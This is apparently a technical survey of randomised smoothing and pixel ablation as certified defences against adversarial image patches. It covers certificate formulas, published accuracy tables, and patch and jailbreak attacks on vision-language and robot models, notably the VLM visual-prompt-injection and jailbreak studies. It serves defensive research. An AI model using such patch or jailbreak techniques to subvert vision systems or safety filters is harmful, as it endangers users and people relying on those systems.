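# Randomised smoothing and pixel-wise randomisation as defences against adversarial image patches

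## Adversarial patches, smoothed classifiers and how robustness is measured

An adversarial patch is a bounded, contiguous region of an image whose pixels an attacker may set to any values, usually to make a computer vision model give a wrong answer. Physical patches are typically printed stickers. Researchers first built patches against image classifiers, neural networks that assign an image one label from a fixed list, and later against models that describe images in words or control robots.

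Randomised smoothing is a family of defences against manipulated inputs that run a model on many altered copies of an image, such as copies with added noise or with most of the picture hidden, and return the most common answer. A patch that can influence only a few copies cannot decide the result, and this has been proved for several of these defences. Pixel-wise randomisation is the variant that alters randomly chosen individual pixels, for example by setting them to zero, regardless of where the patch is. Some versions of it are supported by proofs and others mostly by experiments.

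### What the attacker may do

A threat model states what an attacker can change and what the attacker knows. Most work on patches uses the same threat model, in which the attacker can place a square anywhere in the image and fill it with any valid pixel values, but can't change the rest of the image. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defines the square as m by m pixels. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) spells out what each side knows. The attacker knows the whole defence, including the network's parameters. The defender doesn't know the patch's position or content and has only a conservative estimate of its size. *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues) puts the usual size at 1% to 5% of the image. A square 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

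Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that a guarantee against a square patch also covers every shape that fits inside the square, because an attacker who controls the square can leave some of its pixels unchanged. The guarantee does not cover two separate stickers, or a long thin strip of the same area.

Much of the earlier research on adversarial attacks assumed an attacker who changes every pixel slightly, with a limit on either the change to any one pixel or the combined size of all the changes. A patch attacker can change pixels by any amount but is restricted in where the changes fall. A defence built for one of these attackers therefore doesn't automatically protect against the other. Levine and Feizi also argue that changing every pixel slightly implicitly requires direct access to the network's input, whereas a sticker requires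 access only to the scene in front of the camera. The sticker is visible, but this may not hinder the attacker much, since many systems run without a person checking each image.

### The first patches, and a recent one

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made the first printed patch that worked across arbitrary scenes. They adjusted the patch's pixels step by step to raise the probability of a chosen class, averaged over random training images, positions, rotations and scales. Optimising for average success over random changes is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and attackers later used it against randomised defences. In the best-known demonstration, a standard classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence when the printed sticker was placed next to the banana. Pasting in a picture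 of a real toaster worked far less well, so the patch's effect did not come only from adding a second object to the scene.

These patches were fairly large, covering about 10% of the image to succeed in roughly 90% of cases. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) used a smaller patch, 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, or about 2% of the area, and placed it away from the main object. With valid pixel values, and on images not used to train it, the patch made the classifier rank the attacker's chosen class first in 74.1% of attempts. Karmon and colleagues also tuned patches to a single image and position, but shifting one of these by one pixel restored the original label. Patches trained over random images and positions were far more robust. This matters for every randomised defence, because random changes to the input easily stop a brittle attack, and stopping one is little evidence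 that the defence would stop a patch trained to withstand such changes.

Adversarial patches now also target vision-language models, which generate text from an image and a text prompt. These models convert the image into a series of vectors that a language model processes along with the words of the prompt, so an attacker who controls part of the image controls part of the language model's input. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies patches that make such a model produce text the attacker chose.

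A vision-language-action model outputs robot movements. Developers usually make one by further training a public vision-language model on robot data. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) optimised patches on the public parent model, without access to the robot model. They tested only in simulation, where a patch covering 5% of the camera view cut OpenVLA's task success from 68.75% to 33.2%. A patch of random noise of the same size cut it to 48.98%, which is more than half of the drop. For another robot model, π0.5, the optimised patch cut success only from 96.6% to 93.6%, compared with 94.6% for random noise. Pang and colleagues attribute this smaller effect to heavier retraining of the parent model and to the gradual way in which π0.5 computes its movements.

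### Smoothing as a vote

A smoothed classifier uses a rule to produce altered copies of an image, and an ordinary network, called the base model, labels each copy. Several patch defences use ablations, which are copies that hide all but a chosen set of pixels. If n(c) is the number of copies that the base model assigns to class c, the smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest n(c).

Many of these defences use convolutional networks as base models, which process an image through small local filters. Others use a vision transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into small squares, turns each square into a vector called a token, and relates all tokens to one another through an operation called attention. (The literature on transformers also calls these squares "patches"; they have nothing to do with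 an attack.)

Suppose a defence makes ten copies of a photograph of a stop sign, each showing a different part of it. The base model labels nine copies "stop sign" and one "speed limit". Suppose also that the parts overlap so little that a patch of a given size can be visible in at most three copies, wherever the attacker puts it. This maximum is called the overlap, written Δ, so here Δ = 3. At least seven copies are then identical with and without the patch, and the base model gives them the same labels as before. In the worst case, the patch changes the labels of three copies from "stop sign" to "speed limit". The count is then six to four, and the output is still "stop sign".

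Each captured copy takes one vote from the leading class and gives it to a rival, which narrows the gap by two. This leads to the general rule in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) that the output is certain to stay the same if the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than 2Δ votes. With Δ = 3, the margin must exceed six.

| Votes without a patch | Margin | Worst case after the attack | Guaranteed? |
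|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 8 | 6 to 4 | yes |
| 8 to 1 to 1 | 7 | 5 to 4 to 1 | yes |
| 8 to 2 | 6 | 5 to 5 | no, a tie |
| 7 to 3 | 4 | 4 to 6 | no |

The second and third rows have the same number of votes for the leader and different outcomes. Scattered opposition is less dangerous than united opposition, because the attacker has to lift one particular rival past the leader. (A fixed rule for ties can rescue some cases like the third row. Levine and Feizi break ties by the order of the class list and adjust their condition to match.)

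The argument holds however poorly the base model resists a patch, because it assumes that the attacker controls the vote on every copy in which any part of the patch is visible. All the protection therefore comes from the copies that the patch cannot reach. The main design trade-off is how much of each copy to hide. Hiding more lowers Δ, but it also gives the base model less information, so it makes more mistakes and the margins shrink. Adding noise to every pixel, without hiding any, leaves the patch present in all ten copies. Δ is then ten, counting votes guarantees nothing, and that kind of smoothing needs a different proof.

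The rule also applies to an image that may already contain a sticker. If a deployed system receives an image and the vote margin exceeds 2Δ, any version of the image that differs only inside one square of the stated size would have received the same label, including the version without the sticker. The label may still be wrong, since the classifier can give a large majority of copies the same wrong label.

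### Accuracy, attacks and certificates

Clean accuracy, which Salman and colleagues call standard accuracy, is the share of unattacked images that the defended model classifies correctly. Comparing it with the accuracy of an undefended network shows how much the defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

The quantity that a defender would most like to know is worst-case accuracy: the share of images that the model still classifies correctly whichever patch the attacker chooses and wherever it goes. Chiang and colleagues write it as the average, over images x with true label y, of

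min over patches p and positions l of 1[f(A(x, p, l)) = y],

where f is the model, A pastes patch p into x at position l, and the bracket is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A single successful patch at a single position is enough to turn an image's score to zero. Nobody can search all patches for a large network, so researchers close in on the number from two sides.

Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The experimenter runs an optimisation method and counts the images that are still classified correctly. Every image that the attack breaks is certainly vulnerable, but others may be classified correctly only because the search was poor, so the bound can be very loose. For one defence without a proof of robustness, Chiang and colleagues measured 78% accuracy under a standard attack and 14% under an attack that took the defence into account.

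Certified accuracy gives a lower bound on robustness. A certificate is a proof, for one image, that no attack of a stated kind and size can change the prediction, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that carry a certificate. To certify a vote, one counts the copies for each class and checks the margin against 2Δ. This involves no attack, so a better attack cannot lower the figure. The proof is pessimistic, so an image without a certificate may still be safe. The 7-to-3 image in the table gets no certificate, but perhaps no real patch can capture three copies at once, or perhaps the captured copies would be split among several wrong classes.

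In a hypothetical test, a defended model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly. Of those 800, 600 are still classified correctly under a strong attack, and 400 are certified robust. Clean accuracy is therefore 80%, and worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 60%. That range could narrow if a stronger attack lowered the upper bound or a tighter proof raised the lower one.

Certified accuracy applies to a stated patch size and does not cover larger patches. Measuring it requires labelled images, because each certified answer must be checked for correctness. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat it as an estimate of how robust the system will be in use, not as a guarantee of a correct answer on any individual new image. Comparisons between published figures also depend on the type of certificate. Han and colleagues separate recovery certificates, which guarantee the correct label despite the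 patch, from detection certificates, which guarantee only that the system raises an alarm when attacked. Detection is easier, and an attacker can exploit it by triggering alarms until the system is useless.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker gets the intended output. The rate depends heavily on how success is defined. For the LaVAN patches with valid pixel values, it was 28.3% if the classifier had to name the target class with at least 90% confidence, 74.1% if the target class only had to rank first, and 78.9% if any change from the original class counted. Vision-language models output free text, which has to be compared with the attacker's goal. Sun and colleagues use a second language model to judge whether the output and the target text are synonymous. They also test only images on which the attack works without a defence, so their undefended rate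 is 100% by construction. Like accuracy under attack, a low success rate applies only to the attacks tested.

### Exact and sampled certificates

The toy vote used all ten copies, so its count was exact. The count is also exact for any defence with a short, fixed list of copies. For example, an image 32 pixels wide has only 32 positions for a vertical strip, so the base model can be run on every one. Smoothing over a set this small is called derandomised smoothing. Its certificates are deterministic, meaning that a large enough margin guarantees the conclusion.

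Other defences have too many possible copies to classify them all. There are about 4 × 10^73 ways to keep 45 pixels out of 784, and with continuous noise the number is infinite. The defender then has to draw a random sample of copies and infer from it how the full vote would go. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, drew 100,000 noisy copies per image. They replaced the observed share of votes with a lower confidence limit, chosen so that the probability of issuing a false certificate was at most 0.1%.

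Even if all n sampled copies agree, one can conclude only that the true share is at least α^(1/n), where α is the permitted error. For α = 0.001, this lower bound is 93.3% with 100 copies and 99.993% with 100,000. Because of this caution alone, some images that deserve a certificate will not get one.

The 0.1% is the maximum probability, for each image, that unlucky sampling produces a false certificate. If the certificate is true, no attack within its limits can change the outcome of the full vote, but if it is false, an attacker may be able to change the outcome every time. The 0.1% is therefore not the proportion of attacks that succeed. Across the 500 ImageNet pictures that Cohen and colleagues certified, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5, which hardly changes the total. They still label their figures "approximate" certified accuracy.

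## Adding Gaussian noise to every pixel

The standard form of randomised smoothing adds random noise to every pixel and hides no part of the image. Cohen and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier withstands any change to the image whose total size stays within a certified limit, but a patch can far exceed that limit.

### The certified radius

For each colour value of each pixel, the defender draws an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds it to the image. Colour values here run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 is already heavy noise. The smoothed classifier g is

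g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here x is the image, f is the base model, ε is the noise, and N(0, σ²I) stands for independent Gaussian noise of the same strength on every colour value.

The certificate measures an attack δ by its L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value. An attack of norm 1 could change one colour value from 0 to 1, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files.

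Let pA be the probability that the base model assigns a noisy copy to the leading class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then returns the same class for every attack with a norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With σ = 0.5, a 90-to-10 split gives R = 0.64 and a 99-to-1 split gives R = 1.16.

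The proof starts from the fact that the noisy copies of an attacked image form the same cloud of points as before, shifted by δ. The defender knows only that the base model assigns a share pA of the original cloud to the leading class, so the proof looks for the worst base model that fits this share. With two classes, the worst model has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with all its errors on the side towards which the attacker moves. For that model the leading class keeps a share of

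Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

If the top class starts with 90% of the vote, an attack of norm σ can reduce its share to 61%, and an attack of norm 1.5σ can reduce it to 41%, which loses the vote. The share can fall to one half when ‖δ‖₂ = σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the formula for R when pB = 1 − pA.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that for every attack with a norm above R, some base model with the same pA and pB would give a different answer. A real network is unlikely to behave like this worst-case model, but pA and pB alone can't rule it out. A larger guarantee therefore needs more information about the base model or a different kind of noise.

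### Estimating pA

The defender uses two samples to compute the lower confidence limit on pA. The first, of 100 noisy copies, is used only to guess the leading class. The defender then counts how often that class appears in the main sample of 100,000 copies and computes the limit with the Clopper-Pearson method, which is standard for yes-or-no data. For pB, the defender uses one minus this limit, as if all remaining votes went to a single rival class. The radius is then σ times Φ⁻¹ of the lower limit. If the limit is below one half, the procedure abstains.

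Certifying one picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took 110 seconds. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. At σ = 0.25, predicting with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% accuracy, with abstentions on 12% of images. Abstentions are a weakness because an attack slightly inside the certified radius could bring the vote close to even. The full vote would still favour the right class, but the vote in a small sample would often be too close for the classifier to choose a class.

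### How far a patch moves an image

The following figures are calculated from the formula and are not published results. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, three per pixel. The attacker can change each value by as much as 1, so the norm of the attack can reach √3072, or about 55.

With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the lower limit on pA can't exceed 99.993%. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8 when σ = 1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes the image by a distance of √3, or about 1.73. A square patch m pixels wide can change it by up to m√3, so a radius of 3.8 covers a 2 by 2 patch (3.5) but not a 3 by 3 patch (5.2).

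The norm of 55 applies only if the patch covers pixels at the extremes of the scale. Over a uniformly mid-grey area, each value can change by only 0.5, so the largest possible norm is about 28. This maximum cannot be lower for any other image, because every value between 0 and 1 is at least 0.5 away from one end of the scale. The certificate would cover a faint 32 by 32 patch that changed each value by at most 17 steps out of 255, but a patch attacker can make larger changes.

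Drawing more copies hardly helps either. At σ = 1, a radius of 55 would require about 10^670 copies, all with the same label.

None of this proves that a noise-smoothed classifier fails against every sticker. A network trained on noisy images may well ignore many of them, but the certificate can't show this, so researchers have to test the network with attacks.

### Why stronger noise does not close the gap

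Adding more noise increases R, which is proportional to σ, but it also hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained each base model on images with the same level of noise that it would receive in use, and the models still lost a good deal of accuracy. The table gives their ImageNet results, with the largest possible radius calculated as above.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 | at 3.0 | Largest possible radius |
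|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% | 3.8 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 23 percentage points. Even at σ = 1, fewer than 30% of the images had a certificate large enough to cover one pixel changing from black to white. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, clean accuracy fell from 83% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at σ = 1.

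To reach a radius of 55 with 100,000 copies, σ would have to be about 14.5, more than fourteen times the range from black to white, even if the base model gave every copy the same label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (Goli and Farnia, 2024) explains that the radius is σ times a confidence score, but the score falls as the noise makes the image harder to see. Its method averages the noisy pixels within small regions of similar colour, which removes some of the noise and raises the score. This improves certificates against small changes spread over the image. It is less promising against a patch, because a patch that fills a whole region survives the averaging.

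In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) train a second smoothed model to pick σ for each image, because no single σ works well for both small and large radii. The method adds about 60% to the computation. It improved ImageNet results by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but all three radii are below the 1.73 needed for one pixel.

Higher resolution does not increase the certified radius relative to the largest possible norm of a sticker. Cohen and colleagues showed that an image with twice as many pixels along each side can tolerate twice the σ, because neighbouring pixels average out the noise, and the certified radius doubles as well. But a sticker that covers the same share of the picture is also twice as many pixels wide, so its largest possible norm doubles too.

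### Noise for vision-language models

Vision-language models write free text, which poses a problem even before calculating a radius. If every different wording counted as its own class, hardly any two noisy copies of an image would yield votes for the same class.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* by passing each answer to a second model, an "oracle", that sorts it into a class. For content moderation, the oracle labels each answer harmful or harmless. For a robot, the classes are a fixed list of commands such as "gripper-open", and the oracle only has to correct typing errors. In the general case, the oracle compares each new answer with the earlier ones and groups those that mean the same. The certificate applies to the class, not to the wording. For content moderation, it guarantees that the majority of answers stays harmless,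 but not that any particular answer does.

The oracle also makes mistakes. If it puts a share e of the answers in the wrong one of two classes, and q is the lower limit on the share that it assigns to the leading class, then the limit on the true share is

(q − e)/(1 − 2e).

For q = 0.90 and e = 0.05, this gives 0.944. Random errors pull the observed share towards one half, so the true majority is larger than the observed one. If e is unknown but below one half, q is a safe lower bound. This reasoning requires the oracle to err equally often in both directions, which is a strong assumption for a safety judge. Suppose only 40% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle labels 20% of the harmful ones as harmless but never makes the opposite mistake. It would then label 52% of the answers as harmless, and a large enough sample would certify a harmless majority even though most of the answers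 are harmful.

Seferis and colleagues tested the moderation version on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with σ = 0.5. The attack is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Here the attacker alters the whole image. With 100 noisy copies, the average certified radius was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and about half of the radius from 10,000. On four A100 graphics processors, up to 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38 seconds. A defender can thus get a useful part of the certificate in a few seconds. One of the four prompts the paper plots individually got no certificate, because the model gave mostly harmful answers under noise.

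They didn't test any patches, and sampling limits the certified radius too much to give a useful guarantee against them. With σ = 0.5, 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the largest possible radius is 1.6, which is too small to cover changing even one pixel from black to white. The main experiments also use only harmful prompts, so they don't measure how well LLaVA answers ordinary questions about images this noisy.

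*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures ordinary performance but offers no certificate. The defence uses nine noisy copies of the image with σ = 0.1 and one unaltered copy. It turns the ten answers into vectors, splits the vectors into two groups by similarity, and returns the most central answer of the larger group. Nine noisy copies would be too few for a certificate anyway, because even nine identical votes give a lower bound on pA of only 46% at 99.9% confidence, which is not a majority.

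The attack replaced the original picture with a single adversarial image trained in advance. The table shows the average attack success rate over seven categories of prohibited requests, as judged by a separate safety model.

| Model | Without defence | With SmoothGuard |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The defence roughly halved the success rate, but more than a fifth of the attacks on LLaVA still worked. The noise did little harm to performance on unattacked images. On POPE, a test of whether models hallucinate things in pictures, Qwen improved slightly and LLaVA declined slightly. Qwen's accuracy was best with σ between 0.1 and 0.2 and fell gradually above 0.3. In a separate test of noise levels, attack success fell from 59% without noise to 31% at σ = 0.1 and 26% at σ = 0.3, with no consistent improvement at higher σ. Su and colleagues didn't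 test the defence against patches or against an attack optimised to survive the noise.

The most recent of these methods certifies the image and the text together. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the problem of free text by using LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that they prompt to answer only "Safe" or "Unsafe". The attacker may change the image within an L2 limit and append a few tokens (words or parts of words) to the text. The defence adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes much of it with a denoising model, and replaces some of the appended tokens at random. The proof treats image and text as a single worst-case problem because two separate certificates would not rule out an attack that stays within both limits but changes the joint decision.

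Their average certified radius for images was 3.99 with image noise alone, and 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token. These radii are much larger than those for ImageNet, but they come from a different voting rule. The filter flags an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies are labelled "Unsafe", whereas an ordinary vote would require half. The low threshold alone adds about 3.9σ to the radius, and it makes it very hard to get an unsafe input labelled safe. But a harmless input risks a false alarm if the filter labels more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies "Unsafe".

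Image noise reduced the filter's accuracy only slightly, to 95.3% of its noise-free level at σ = 0.5 and 91.9% at σ = 1. Replacing a quarter of the tokens throughout the prompt did far more harm, cutting accuracy to about a third. Each input needed 10,000 copies, which took about 156 seconds on an H100 graphics processor for the image alone and about 500 seconds for image and text. Delattre and colleagues tested no patches either. Even with their lenient threshold, if all 10,000 copies gave the same result at σ = 1, the radius would be about 7.2, enough for a patch of only 4 by 4 pixels.

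## Showing the model only a few random pixels

Hiding most of an image's pixels at random can keep the patch out of many copies of the image, which Gaussian noise cannot do. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) builds a certified defence on this idea, called randomised ablation. It keeps k randomly chosen pixels, hides the rest, and takes a vote over the model's predictions on thousands of such copies.

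The defence is only useful if a network can recognise objects from a few scattered pixels. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran's *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had found that networks do this surprisingly well, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. A network trained and tested on CIFAR-10 images with 90% of the pixels removed classified 81.1% of them correctly, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary network on complete images. On German traffic signs, accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points. Hosseini and colleagues also let an attacker change 3% of the pixels and found that removing more pixels made the attacks less effective, but they did not prove any guarantee of robustness.

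### Encoding hidden pixels and training the base model

Levine and Feizi encode pixels so that the base model can distinguish hidden ones from black ones. They store each brightness value s, between 0 and 1, as the pair (s, 1 − s), so black becomes (0, 1) and white becomes (1, 0). A hidden pixel gets the "null" value (0, 0), which no real brightness can produce. A colour pixel has six numbers instead of three, and all six are zero if it is hidden. Apart from these extra inputs, the base model is a standard convolutional network.

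The exact encoding of hidden pixels had little effect on clean accuracy. Filling them with the average colour of the training images lowered it from 78.3% to 77.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 96.7% to 96.3% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Few real pixels have exactly the average colour, so the network can still distinguish the hidden ones.

Random colours would be a much worse choice, because the base model would no longer know which pixels are genuine. Levine and Feizi compared their defence with a method that replaces pixels in this way. For pictures of ImageNet size, they calculated that an ablated copy carries more than twice as much information about the original as a randomly recoloured copy with about the same number of genuine pixels. (The calculation assumes that all possible images are equally likely, which is not true of photographs.)

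The base model trains on ablated images, with the same k that is used at prediction time. Each training batch gets a new random selection of pixels, which all images in the batch share to save time. The networks still memorised much of their training data. With k = 25, the CIFAR-10 base model correctly classified 83% of ablated training images but only 58% of ablated test images. A larger network did no better at this k. This overfitting is a serious weakness for certification, which requires the base model to correctly classify a large majority of an image's ablated copies.

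### How often a copy includes part of the patch

Suppose an image has height h and width w, and the attacker changes ρ of its hw pixels. For a square patch m pixels wide, ρ = m². Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The defender can choose the k visible pixels in C(hw, k) ways, and C(hw − ρ, k) of these avoid every attacked pixel. The share of selections that include at least one attacked pixel is therefore

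Δ = 1 − C(hw − ρ, k) / C(hw, k).

This is the overlap again, now as a share of all possible copies.

As before, the attack can change the base model's answer only on copies that include an attacked pixel, so a leading class with probability p keeps at least p − Δ. The defence can thus issue a certificate if

p > 0.5 + Δ,

because the class then keeps more than half of the vote.

Levine and Feizi estimate p with Cohen and colleagues' two-sample procedure, but with samples of 1,000 and 10,000 copies and a confidence level of 95%. They repeated the MNIST and ImageNet certifications at 99.9% with 100,000 copies, and the median certificates didn't change.

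### A 5 by 5 patch

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so a 5 by 5 patch covers 25 of them, or 2.4%. With k = 25 visible pixels, the first falls outside the patch with probability 999/1,024. If it does, the second falls outside with probability 998/1,023, and so on. The product of all 25 factors, each about 0.975, is 0.535, so nearly half of the copies (Δ = 0.465) include some of the patch.

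The leading class then needs a probability above 96.5%, so roughly 9,680 of the 10,000 sampled copies must be assigned to it. With k = 50, Δ rises to 0.72 and the class would need a probability of 122%, so no certificate is possible. The largest k that allows any certificate against this patch is 27.

In the table below, Δ and the required probability come from the formula. Levine and Feizi measured the accuracies for their 2020 paper on patches, where randomised ablation was a baseline.

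| Dataset | Visible pixels k | Δ | Required probability | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.46 | 96.5% | 68.3% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.72 | impossible | 74.7% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.93 | impossible | 81.0% | 0% |
| MNIST | 5 | 0.15 | 65.0% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.28 | 77.8% | 75.0% | 5.4% |
| MNIST | 15 | 0.39 | 88.8% | 86.3% | 4.3% |
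| MNIST | 20 | 0.48 | 98.1% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| MNIST | 25 | 0.56 | impossible | 93.2% | 0% |

With k = 25, the smoothed classifier gets 68% of CIFAR-10 images right even though its base model is right on only 58% of individual copies, because the correct class only needs the most votes. A certificate requires nearly all the votes to agree, which happens for few images. The zeros marked "impossible" in the table would remain even if the base model never made a mistake.

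On MNIST the required probability is much lower at small k, but five random pixels often show little except background, and the classifier recognises only a third of the digits. Adding pixels soon makes the classifier accurate, but by then too many copies include part of the patch. No value of k gave both good clean accuracy and a useful number of certificates.

The largest usable k is roughly 0.69 divided by the share of the image that the patch covers, so higher resolution doesn't help. For a sticker of 32 by 32 pixels on a 224 by 224 image, k can be at most 33 visible pixels out of 50,176. The smallest number that Levine and Feizi tried on ImageNet was 500, which gave a clean accuracy of 52.8%. Lighter random masking, which leaves most pixels visible, almost always shows part of a sticker this size, so this proof can't guarantee its robustness.

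### Better tuning

The method can do better than the 13.3% on CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi tried no k below 25 there, and a smaller k lowers the probability needed for certification. With k = 15, Δ is 0.31 and a probability of 81% is enough. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, tuned k on separate validation images and certified 28.2% of test images against a 5 by 5 patch, slightly below the 30.3% that Chiang and colleagues certified with an earlier defence.

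*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) raised the figure to 36.4% by estimating the vote share of each class separately. The condition p > 0.5 + Δ treats all votes against the leading class as votes for a single rival. With separate estimates, the leader only has to be ahead of the runner-up by more than 2Δ, as in the toy vote with ten copies. With Δ = 0.465, the lead must exceed 93 percentage points, so a leader at 95% would qualify if its strongest rival had 1%, although it would fail the simpler condition. Jia and colleagues also refined the formula for the certificate, but this made a negligible difference on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

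### Protection for any set of pixels

The formula for Δ depends on how many pixels the attacker changes, not on where they are. The certificates in the table therefore cover any 25 pixels, whether they form a square, a thin line, several small stickers or isolated dots. This guarantee is broader than the patch threat model requires. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison on 24-pixel rectangles, the tuned defence with the improved count certified 37.3% of CIFAR-10 images whatever the rectangle's shape. The share certified by a defence that shows connected strips ranged from 72.7% for the most favourable shape to 0% for the least favourable.

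Randomised ablation was designed for attacks on scattered pixels, and it does far better against them than Gaussian noise. Jia and colleagues compared the two methods on 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For Gaussian noise, they used the best of five noise levels for each number of changed pixels. For ablation, they kept 50 pixels per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. The table shows certified accuracy, with their improved count for ablation.

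| Changed pixels | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, ablation | ImageNet, noise | ImageNet, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 74.6% | 22.6% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 69.0% | 12.0% | 61.8% |
| 5 | 0% | 63.6% | 0% | 60.8% |

The certificates still cover few pixels. Levine and Feizi report the median certificate over all test images, counting misclassified images as having none. At the best k for each dataset, the median was 8 pixels on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. Sixteen pixels make a 4 by 4 square, which is 0.03% of a 224 by 224 image. The ImageNet median is low partly because the classifier got 39% of the images wrong. Among the images with a certificate for the correct class, the median was 33 pixels.

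Real attacks may need to change many more pixels than the certificate covers. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi tested an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs to search for the smallest set of pixels to change. It had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat their defence, compared with 9 for an undefended network and 22 for the best earlier defence. They tested only 275 images, because each step of the attack required 10,000 copies of the image. A stronger attack might need fewer pixels.

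Hammoudeh and Lowd's own defence also uses scattered pixels but involves no random sampling. It divides the image into fixed groups of pixels spread evenly over the picture and trains a separate small network on each group. Every pixel belongs to exactly one group, so changing 25 pixels can affect at most 25 networks. With 180 networks, each given only five or six pixels, the defence certified 37.8% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5 by 5 patch with an ordinary vote and 41.0% with an added run-off round. A version with 115 networks took about 7 milliseconds to certify an image, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomised ablation with 100,000 copies.

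Researchers can also try to prove that an ordinary network resists changes to a few pixels, without making any copies. This is hard because there are about 2.4 × 10^12 ways to choose 5 pixels from a 28 by 28 image. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) checks many of these sets together and splits a group only when it can't prove the whole group safe. On small networks for digits and clothing, with five changed pixels, it completed the proof in 641 of 740 cases in which no successful attack was known. With six pixels, the share fell to 57%. On CIFAR-10, the researchers tested only three pixels and succeeded on four of five images. A network certified this way runs once per image, whereas Deng and colleagues describe ablation as giving strong certificates but needing considerable computation in use. None of these proofs covers more than six changed pixels, while a 5 by 5 patch has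 25.

### Why the proof cannot simply be improved for patches

The certificate does not use the fact that a patch is connected, and adding that information would not strengthen it when pixels are chosen independently of their position. A random selection is exactly as likely to include at least one pixel of a 5 by 5 square as at least one of 25 isolated pixels, so Δ stays the same.

Jia and colleagues proved that for any attack that changes more pixels than their certificate allows, including one confined to a square, some base model with the same estimated vote shares would lose the vote or tie. A larger guarantee would therefore need further assumptions about the base model, or a different way of choosing the visible pixels.

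The second option is promising because each scattered pixel is a separate chance for the patch to appear in a copy. Levine and Feizi illustrate this with a 3 by 3 patch on an 8 by 8 image. Four random pixels include part of the patch in 46% of selections. A connected 2 by 2 block shows the same number of pixels but touches the patch in only 16 of its 64 possible positions, or 25%.

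## Showing the model one strip or block at a time

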